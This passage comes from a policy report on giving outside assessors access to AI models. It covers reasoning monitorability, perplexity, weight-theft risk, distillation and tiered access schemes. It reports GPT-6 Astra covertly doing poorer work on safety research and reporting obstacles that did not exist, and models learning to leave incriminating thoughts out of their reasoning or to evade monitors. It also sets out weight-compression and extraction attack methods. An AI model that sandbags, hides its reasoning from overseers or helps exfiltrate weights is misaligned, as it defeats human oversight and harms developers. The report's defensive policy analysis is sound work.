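Both models are now old, so the rates describe past systems. The nearest thing to a replication, a paper that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, disputes the measure more than the finding. A hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the mention test had counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. The 25 per cent may therefore understate how much the text reflected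 the hints' influence. But this doesn't help an assessor much if she can't recognise that influence by reading the text.

Newer evidence comes from ordinary work. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, doing poor work on safety research, for example by reporting obstacles that did not exist. In a follow-up test with matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was framed as work on capabilities. In most of the original sessions, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and usually at most a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said there was no evidence of strategy, and that the model might simply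 find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them. The chain of thought left out what an assessor would want to know, even though nobody had asked the model to hide it.

Showing a monitor the model's reasoning can make it miss more violations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, so this is weak evidence. The model's account of its actions may have made them look reasonable. However, Exame mentions tests presented at the ICML conference in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems that they missed when they saw only actions.

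### Why it is becoming less informative

When OpenAI released Astra, it said that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

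OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol and drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is only partly reassuring. If the monitors relied on the reasoning text, they may have raised fewer flags because misbehaviour had become harder to see rather than less common. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought.

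Press reports blamed a design called recurrent depth, in which a model does part of its reasoning internally without writing it out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that monitoring might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Later research by OpenAI partly supports him. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, but so does better prediction of text in the first stage of training. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This weakens the argument from necessity, because a problem that one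 model can solve only by writing out its steps may be easy enough for the next to solve without writing them.

A fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power to run, as Inc. Russia notes in its account of OpenAI's research. Developers therefore have some choice about how monitorable their models are, and a commercial reason to make them less monitorable. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability.

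### What the perplexity figures show

In late November 2026, OpenAI released data on that first stage of training, in which a base model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports how well successive base models predict a set of the company's own code that was kept out of training. For N tokens x_1 to x_N, the measure is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

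which is the average log-probability of the correct next token with the sign reversed. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent.

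Outsiders can infer something about the pace of progress from OpenAI's perplexity score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply in 2026. Most of OpenAI's progress during the flat period must have come from later training, including reasoning training, which the score does not capture. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

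Comparing numbers across companies is harder because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set. Anyone without that access cannot verify the numbers.

Perplexity bears on written reasoning only indirectly, through the finding that models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for that link and asks every leading developer to publish how its perplexity scores relate to the length of task its models can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders would learn more from this than from perplexity alone, but they still wouldn't learn what a given transcript left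 out. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they have something like a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Three duties a law could impose

A law could require developers to give assessors the unedited reasoning from the tests they run, including what the model wrote about its plans, its misunderstandings and its suspicions of being tested. The right to ask the model follow-up questions would also help, because *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors did better when they could also read the model's reasoning about such questions. Assessors would also benefit from choosing their own tools. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models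 from one family may share blind spots. Even with all of this access, assessors would not see the steps that the model never wrote, or know whether training had taught it to leave them out.

A duty to publish a monitorability measure would inform the public as well, without requiring the company to share any reasoning text with outsiders. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers for something close to this, with standard tests and the results, methods and limitations reported in system cards, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recalls. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, have since released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its main score, g-mean². This is usually defined as the share of bad cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches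 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a less demanding alternative. Any capable language model rates the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer), though a fluent false justification might do well on both.

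Controllability scores can reveal a trend that no single transcript would. In one test, a model must reason under an arbitrary restriction, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A low score is good because it suggests that the model cannot easily disguise its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports scores of 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra on reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

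A legal duty would have to specify the test conditions, though. OpenAI's first published score, in March 2026, was 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the test used chains of 10,000 characters, and longer chains produce lower scores, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains. The research behind that score found that a common kind of reinforcement learning made reasoning much less controllable, whereas OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can make it more controllable. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. The score is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that any particular chain of thought is false. Outsiders also could not verify the score without access to the unedited reasoning.

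The remaining option is to require developers to disclose whether training rewarded or penalized the content of a model's written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. If the grader can see the chain of thought and lowers the score for bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. An assessor could then read every transcript, find no bad intentions, and be unable to tell whether the model had none or had learned to leave them out.

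Developers have accidentally let graders see models' chains of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's disclosure that this happened in some of the training of recent models, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including its evidence that monitorability had not suffered. A duty to disclose known pressure on chains of thought would not have covered these accidents until someone discovered them, so developers would also need to check for them. Disclosure would take little effort and reveal few secrets, but it would not show how large the effect was. Measuring that requires testing the model, and Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, agreed in November 2026 to examine whether the reasoning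 behind any subversion would be detectable.

A developer disclosing whether training put pressure on a model's reasoning would also need to state what the training rewarded, because some of this pressure is meant to make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for reasoning that carries more information about their output. Monitorability improved in all three models that received this training. Their reasoning had previously become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor. If the disclosure asked only for a yes or no, a developer who used this method and one who penalised incriminating thoughts would both have to answer yes.

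## What could go wrong if internals are opened, and which safeguards help?

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning partly because competitors could train on it. Developers have similar worries about other kinds of access. Some of the possible harms would be permanent, while developers could repair others fairly quickly. Deeper access isn't always riskier, and several of the risks already exist for any model the public can chat with.

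### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, train away its refusals and pass copies on. The developer cannot get the weights back or correct the copies. Giving an assessor a copy increases this risk, because a thief can then target whichever of the developer and the assessor has weaker security. An assessor who works through an interface adds much less risk, mainly that an attacker could use her account or code to reach the machines that hold the weights.

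An attacker who has broken in still has to move a very large file without anyone noticing. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled this for a server that answers customers. If the theft takes T days and the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing it each day, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

If a theft of model weights has a 1 per cent chance of being detected each day, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time when it takes 100 days and 90 per cent of the time when it takes 10. The defence therefore depends mostly on how long the theft takes, and compressing the weights shortens it. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they count as a sixteenfold reduction. After some retraining, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent lower than the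 original's. When they modelled a theft, compression cut the time needed from months to days.

The study involved no actual theft, and it did not show that a model of the largest size still works well after compression. It found that larger models could be compressed with less numerical error, so the risk of theft may increase as models grow. A hidden watermark in the weights required few resources and was fairly robust, but it can only help trace a stolen copy.

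### Working out a model from its answers

An outsider may be able to learn some of a model's weights without breaking in. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This also revealed the models' unpublished widths, the number of activations passed from layer to layer at each position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They used features that OpenAI then offered to ordinary customers, including log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

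The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that existing methods for copying small networks exactly did not scale to production language models.

An interface can leak information about a model's raw scores even after log-probabilities are removed. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied interfaces that return only tokens but let users adjust the odds of particular ones. They recovered information about the raw scores that even a full set of log-probabilities would not contain. The attack worked on a small public model for all 128 test inputs on each of three common serving programs. They also describe a change to the arithmetic that suppresses this leak under certain conditions.

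Interfaces that return activations raise a more serious concern, which is that an assessor might use them to recover the model's weights. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) studies an attacker who can choose the inputs to one component of a transformer (the standard design for language models) and see its raw outputs. The attacker recovered the directions of the component's hidden weights with an average alignment of 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. An assessor who can alter activations comes closer to this control than one who can only type prompts. Theoretical results do not yet extend to large models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which studies how to recover weights from outputs, describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications.

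The evidence is therefore good for widths and single layers but weak for whole models. A developer cannot take back a model's width after a competitor learns it, but it can close the interface, and the width will matter less once a newer model replaces the old one.

### Copying by training on outputs

A competitor can distill a model's abilities through black-box access, without its weights. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

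In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that those three companies and three others had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. Tom's Hardware reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that China has rejected the claims. The accusers have commercial or political interests, and outsiders cannot check the account records on which Anthropic relied. If the claims are true, nobody can reverse the copying. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

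Refusing access to assessors would do little to prevent copying, since a copier can pose as a customer. Tom's Hardware notes that copiers also buy logs of legitimate users' conversations with the models. An assessor's transcripts deserve more protection if they include unedited reasoning, because Anthropic and the agencies allege that copiers have tried to extract it. A large evaluation could produce as many exchanges as DeepSeek's alleged 150,000, so a leaked set of transcripts could be useful to copiers.

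Defences against copying may also interfere with assessments. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. An assessor who opens an account and sends thousands of similar prompts looks much like a copier. Unless the developer exempts her, she may measure altered responses instead of the ones customers receive.

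### Special permissions and know-how

Some of the most useful permissions reveal no internals. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious assessor could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to get help with a cyberattack. This requires only black-box access, so a rule that treats deeper access as more dangerous would not cover this risk. The developer can close the assessor's account immediately, but it cannot undo an attack she has already carried out.

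The same work can expose weaknesses in a model's safeguards. An assessor who can read a filter's verdicts, or train the model on her own data, may learn which requests get through. With outside-the-box access, she may also see the filter's thresholds and the developer's collections of hostile prompts. Attackers could use any of this if it leaked. The developer can usually repair the damage while it still runs the model. In *Activating ASL-3 protections* (2025), Anthropic said it believed it could quickly fix newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), for example by training a new filter on similar ones. Until the developer fixes a weakness, anyone who knows about it can exploit it.

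The harm from a leaked trade secret is harder to repair. Trade-secret law may give the developer a remedy, but the competitor would still have the information. Competitors would value knowing how a developer selects and filters its training data, produces synthetic data and builds the software that lets a model act as an agent. Charnock and colleagues warn that an assessor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry such know-how from one to another, though they present this as a possibility, not as something that has happened. These secrets lie mostly outside the model, so a duty to open activations and gradients need not reveal them. An assessor can, for example, test whether a model detects that it is in a test without learning how the developer filtered its training data.

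### Publishing the weights

Open-weight release exposes a model's internals completely. Anyone can read every weight, compute gradients, alter activations and train the model further, including to remove its refusals. The developer can't recall the model, so when someone finds a weakness, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic argues that releasing a distilled model's weights multiplies the danger, because its capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control.

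Outside researchers benefit greatly when model internals are opened. They can assess an open-weight model without a contract and repeat anyone else's experiment. For example, Goyal and colleagues used published models to measure the value of hidden layers.

Even so, publishing the weights may not reveal the training data, the training methods or the developer's internal test results. If the developer also sells access to the model online, an assessor cannot tell from the published weights which filters the developer applies to that version, or whether it runs the same weights. A law that accepted open weights as full transparency would leave assessors without most of the information they want beyond the model itself.

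### Bringing the test to the weights

An assessor can do much of the same work on a closed model without receiving the weights. She writes a program, such as one that trains a probe on 3,000 transcripts. The developer checks the program, runs it on the machines that hold the model, inspects the results and sends her only those results.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version of this for the developer's own staff. The draft is for companies that need to resist the most capable state attackers, and it aims to make that level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. All interpretability work would happen inside a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building. Only cryptographically signed code that had passed testing could run there. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it does not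 describe what those companies do now.

Inspecting each program separately may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips have no mechanism to stop someone from combining several permitted operations into a leak. *CloakLM* (2026) describes attacks on a machine's memory and internal connections that ordinary software isolation does not stop, a particular problem when a developer rents hardware. Inspection can also weaken the assessment, because a developer who reads the assessor's program may learn what she is testing for and prepare the model to pass.

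An activation interface removes the need to inspect code because it offers only a fixed set of operations. The assessor sends a prompt and names a layer, and the developer's server runs the model and returns the activations. A fuller interface would also let her suppress a group of neurons and read the changed reply, which she needs to do to study whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. She cannot run analyses the interface doesn't support, and returning raw activations sends a lot of data outside the developer's systems.

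### How much data has to leave

Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, for a total of 1 TB, and an assessor runs a million tokens through it every day. She wants to use a lie-detecting probe on one layer, which produces 16,384 activations per token. At two bytes each, the activations take up about 33 KB per token, or 33 GB per day. If the developer runs the probe and returns only a two-byte score per token, the day's results take up 2 MB.

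A thief could try to send out pieces of the weights in place of the permitted data. The table shows how long this would take using the whole daily allowance. The last column assumes the thief first compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each, as Brown and colleagues did with their small model, which would reduce 1 TB to about 144 GB.

| Data the assessor receives | Per token | Per million tokens | Time to remove 1 TB | Time to remove 144 GB |
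|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for all of 100,000 possible tokens | 200 KB | 200 GB | 5 days | 17 hours |
| Activations from one layer | 33 KB | 33 GB | 31 days | 4 days |
| Reply or reasoning text | About 4 bytes | 4 MB | 680 years | 98 years |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 2 MB | 1,370 years | 197 years |

If only scores need to leave, the developer can limit outgoing data to 2 MB a day, or about 23 bytes a second, and investigate anything above that. Sending out activations would require a limit over 16,000 times higher, which would let the compressed model out within a week. Brown and colleagues suggest that some large models might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight. Even then, stealing the model under the 2 MB limit would take about 17 years.

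Anthropic already uses limits of this kind, which it called preliminary in 2025. It blocks suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing weights. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief who controlled much of its systems would struggle to extract the weights before being caught. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into the hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They point out that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Exporting every layer's activations would break that condition, because for a model with 100 layers they would come to 3.3 TB per million tokens, more than three times the size of the model.

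A limit on the amount of data protects only secrets that take up a lot of space. A model's width is a single number. Carlini and colleagues had to pay to discover it, but an assessor would learn it from the first set of activations she received. A prompt that defeats a filter might fit in a kilobyte. Unedited reasoning takes up little more space than probe scores, so its size is no reason to withhold it from an assessor, although the risk of copying might be.

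An assessor who accepts scores instead of activations cannot try another probe on the same activations or search them for something nobody had thought to look for. When the probe flags an honest reply, she cannot inspect the activations to see why. Goyal and colleagues suspected that their probes might have learned to detect the instruction to lie, and an assessor with only scores would have to investigate that by submitting more prompts. She must also trust the developer to run her probe on the right model.

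A small export of activations would help, because the assessor could develop her probe on this sample and then receive only scores for the rest of the assessment. One hundred transcripts of 100 tokens each would produce about 330 MB from one layer, roughly 0.2 per cent of the size of the compressed weights. That many transcripts was enough to train fairly good probes for instructed lies.

### Working on the developer's premises

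An assessor who needs to explore the activations freely can do so at the developer's office, using a company computer with no wireless connection and a temporary account that expires on an agreed date. She can look at as many activations as she likes because none of them leave the building. Charnock and colleagues describe escorts, personnel screening and supervised reading rooms as routine in other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the assessor's team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. But the assessor could not tell what the summary had left out, as with summaries of a model's reasoning.

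Least privilege means giving each person only the access that her task requires. An assessor checking for sandbagging might get permission to fine-tune the model but not to see the training data. Logs record who connected, which files they opened and what operations they ran. Together, these safeguards limit what one dishonest or careless person can take and make leaks easier to trace. The assessor may also want a copy of the log to help her show later which tests she ran.

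Confidentiality agreements are the main protection for secrets that an assessor can remember. They deter leaks and give the developer grounds to sue, but they can also prevent the assessor from publishing her findings, which leads to disputes over redaction. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant deeper access already do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public.

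These measures need no new technology, and some of them protect weights today. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* covers more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise any access to the weights and a rule that staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Such controls also take up staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate burden of outside access. A shared standard for assessments and a single employee to handle the assessor's requests would reduce that burden.

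### Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

With the safeguards above, either the developer sees the assessor's test or the assessor has to trust the developer's answer. Cryptography and special hardware might remove both problems.

A secure enclave usually means a protected part of a processor. Thiergart and colleagues use the term "weight enclave" for something different, a building full of machines. Data enters a secure enclave encrypted, and the computer's owner cannot read what happens inside. The processor also issues a signed statement of which program it is running, which outsiders can check. The developer could load its weights and the assessor could load her test questions, and each would receive only the agreed result.

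This is not ready for routine use with the largest models. The memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues note. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require all parties to be online at once, and that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

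A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. The developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights and attach to each answer a proof that the model with that fingerprint had produced it. An assessor could then detect substituted responses like those that Goyal and colleagues simulated. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the time needed for such proofs at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. At 500 seconds per token, a 300-token reply would take nearly two days.

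Rerunning the model takes far less computation. A second server, which also holds the weights, repeats the computation with the same random settings and checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues developed this check to catch thieves who hide weights in a model's replies. On a model with 30 billion weights, it left a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to hide data in. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a system that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

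An assessor could also use the same check to find out whether the answers she received came from the model she was supposed to be testing. Rinberg and colleagues cite related work in which the check detected, almost perfectly and within 300 tokens, that a provider had substituted a compressed version of a model. However, if the developer runs the second server, the assessor still has to trust the developer to report the result accurately, and anyone else who runs it needs a copy of the weights.

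## How do tiered schemes decide who sees what?

Safeguards reduce the danger of opening a model's internals, but someone still has to decide who may see which of them. Tiered schemes do this with levels, though schemes with similar levels may sort different things. One may sort audiences, giving the public a summary of an assessment and the regulator the full version. Others sort models by how dangerous they seem, developers by size, or findings by how much confidence people need to have in them.

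The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, sorts services by size. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, and ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The FRONTIER Act, covered in the next section, also has size tiers. Size is easy to measure, and a threshold spares small companies the expense of extra duties, but size is a poor guide to what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and such a model has no outside users to count.

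Tiering access by estimated risk can become circular. Suppose a developer believes its new model poses little risk, so it lets assessors see only prompts and replies. They find no serious faults, and the developer takes this as confirmation. If the model was sandbagging, the assessors may have lacked the tools to notice. The initial risk estimate therefore needs other evidence, such as an earlier and deeper assessment of a similar model.

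How much an assessor could see is also different from how much her findings prove, though the two are easy to confuse. Of two scales published in January 2026, one measures access and the other measures confidence.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside assessors but does not define that term in practical terms, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels. Each level specifies what the assessor can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

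| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: prompts and replies, chain of thought, versions from several stages of training, a version that does not refuse, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the assessor's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' verdicts | White-box: all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct inspection of the filters |
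| Information | "Minimal": standing instructions to the model, topics left out of the training data, design and performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | "Substantial": settings for tools and sampling, methods of internal tests | "Comprehensive": breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, collections of hostile prompts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
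| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |
| Proposed match to the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The labels are a little misleading. AL1's "minimal" information includes the design of the safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere count as substantial disclosure. They put it in AL1 because the code expects assessors to check whether safeguards work. AL2's "substantial" information adds nothing about training data or safeguards. The scale also has a gap in the middle. Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but AL2 includes no activations and AL3 includes all of them. A developer who opened one late layer, which helped a great deal in the lie-detection experiment, would fall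 between the two. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, since they intend their list as a menu and do not expect a developer to offer model access, information and time all at the same level.

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the EU code using their own interpretation. In the code, "best practice" means the techniques developers generally accept as best, "state of the art" means the forefront of research and practice, and "more innovative" means anything beyond that. They warn that meeting either of the lower two standards may not be enough to comply. They based the levels on what developers had made public, and knew of no outside assessor who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They considered AL2 clearly within reach.

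A scale tied to current practice changes as practice does. Once several developers give assessors access to their models' activations, white-box access stops being innovative and becomes the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues expect to revise the levels for this reason. A law that required "state-of-the-art access" would keep up with the industry, but it would let developers determine how quickly the requirement rises. Listing the required items in the law would be clearer, but the list would go out of date sooner.

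### Why time belongs on the scale

External assessors had about one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of what AL1 requires. In one to three weeks, an assessor can run existing tests, try some hostile prompts and find obvious weaknesses, but she usually can't design a new test, repair a broken one or repeat a surprising result. More time also makes her other access more useful. The developer's full test reports are of little use if she has no time to read them, and most white-box methods take longer to set up than a list of prompts.

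Deeper access can sometimes save time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a prompt once in a thousand attempts. An assessor who samples 1,000 replies has a chance of

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

of never seeing it. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text that she supplies, she can submit the dangerous answer herself and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum is the log-probability of the whole answer, and she gets it from a single run. The saving is smaller in practice, because the same dangerous information could appear in many different wordings. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability also depends on what it happens to write in its chain of thought.

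A longer assessment requires more supervision from the developer's staff and may delay the release. Developers also often keep changing a model in the weeks before release, so an assessor who starts four weeks early may test a version that customers never use.

### Levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident the assessor can be in her conclusions. The levels differ mainly in what she has to take on trust.

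| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What still rests on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions, chain of thought, logits, some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | That the parts examined are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the assessor | $1 million or more |
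| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one assessor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independently chosen teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

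At AAL-1, an assessor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but she could not rule out that the company had concealed something. At AAL-2, she reruns some of the developer's own tests and checks that the model she is testing is the one customers use. This can expose careless work and results the developer selected because they looked good, but it probably would not expose a sustained fraud. At AAL-3, records of computing use should reveal any large training run the company did not mention.

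AAL-4 is meant to work even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Assessors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and employees could collect a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this to arms control and suggest it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the US and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, and the dates they suggest (possibly early and late 2027) assume heavy investment soon. They call the cost figures very uncertain.

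An access level describes what an assessor receives, while an assurance level describes what other people may conclude from her work. She could have AL3 access to one model for five weeks and still not know that the company had secretly trained another, because AL3 does not include the records of computing use she would need to discover it. A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

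The level numbers do not match between schemes either. AAL-1 includes logits, but AL1 includes neither logits nor log-probabilities. A three-week audit can qualify for AAL-1, while AL1 requires at least four weeks. A regulator could avoid this confusion by deciding what it needs to know, and how sure it needs to be, before working out what access that requires. Black-box tests may be enough to find out whether a model can explain a known attack when its filters are off, but no amount of access to the declared model will show whether the company has hidden a more capable one.

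### A precedent in EU platform law

The EU already has a legal scheme for giving trusted outsiders confidential company data. Under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can apply for non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

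Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, but they do not have to live in the EU. A company that tests AI models for paying developers would probably struggle to qualify. Applicants should also start at the lowest tier, since the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would meet their needs.

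The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform is established, decides whether to approve a request. It has 80 working days to approve the request or explain its refusal, and can extend the deadline in justified cases. It also decides whether the researcher can download the data or must use a secure environment that records what she does and gives her access only to the data in the request. The operator of that environment must provide enough computing power for the project. The platform cannot restrict which analytical tools she uses unless the coordinator has included the restriction in the terms. Under a comparable rule for AI, a regulator would have decided whether AISI had to process raw reasoning with OpenAI's own models.

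If a platform objects, commercial concerns can justify changing the means of access, for example by adding security or confidentiality conditions, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. This principle would transfer well to model internals, because a developer worried about exporting activations could propose an interface or a visit to its premises but could not simply refuse.

The timetable would work badly for AI models. If the platform rejects the coordinator's decision on its objection, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The parties then have 20 working days to start mediation and up to 40 to finish it. Together with the original 80, these steps can take 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting the time spent on the objection itself. A developer could release a model and replace it in that time. The procedure suits research on platforms that operate for years,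 but an assessor who needs to test a model before release would have to be vetted in advance.

The process has been slow so far. It opened in October 2025, and by 19 May 2026 coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained data by then. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller said that coordinators had still approved nobody by mid-September. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google. This conflicts with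 Weller's account, though AlgorithmWatch may only have had an application under way.

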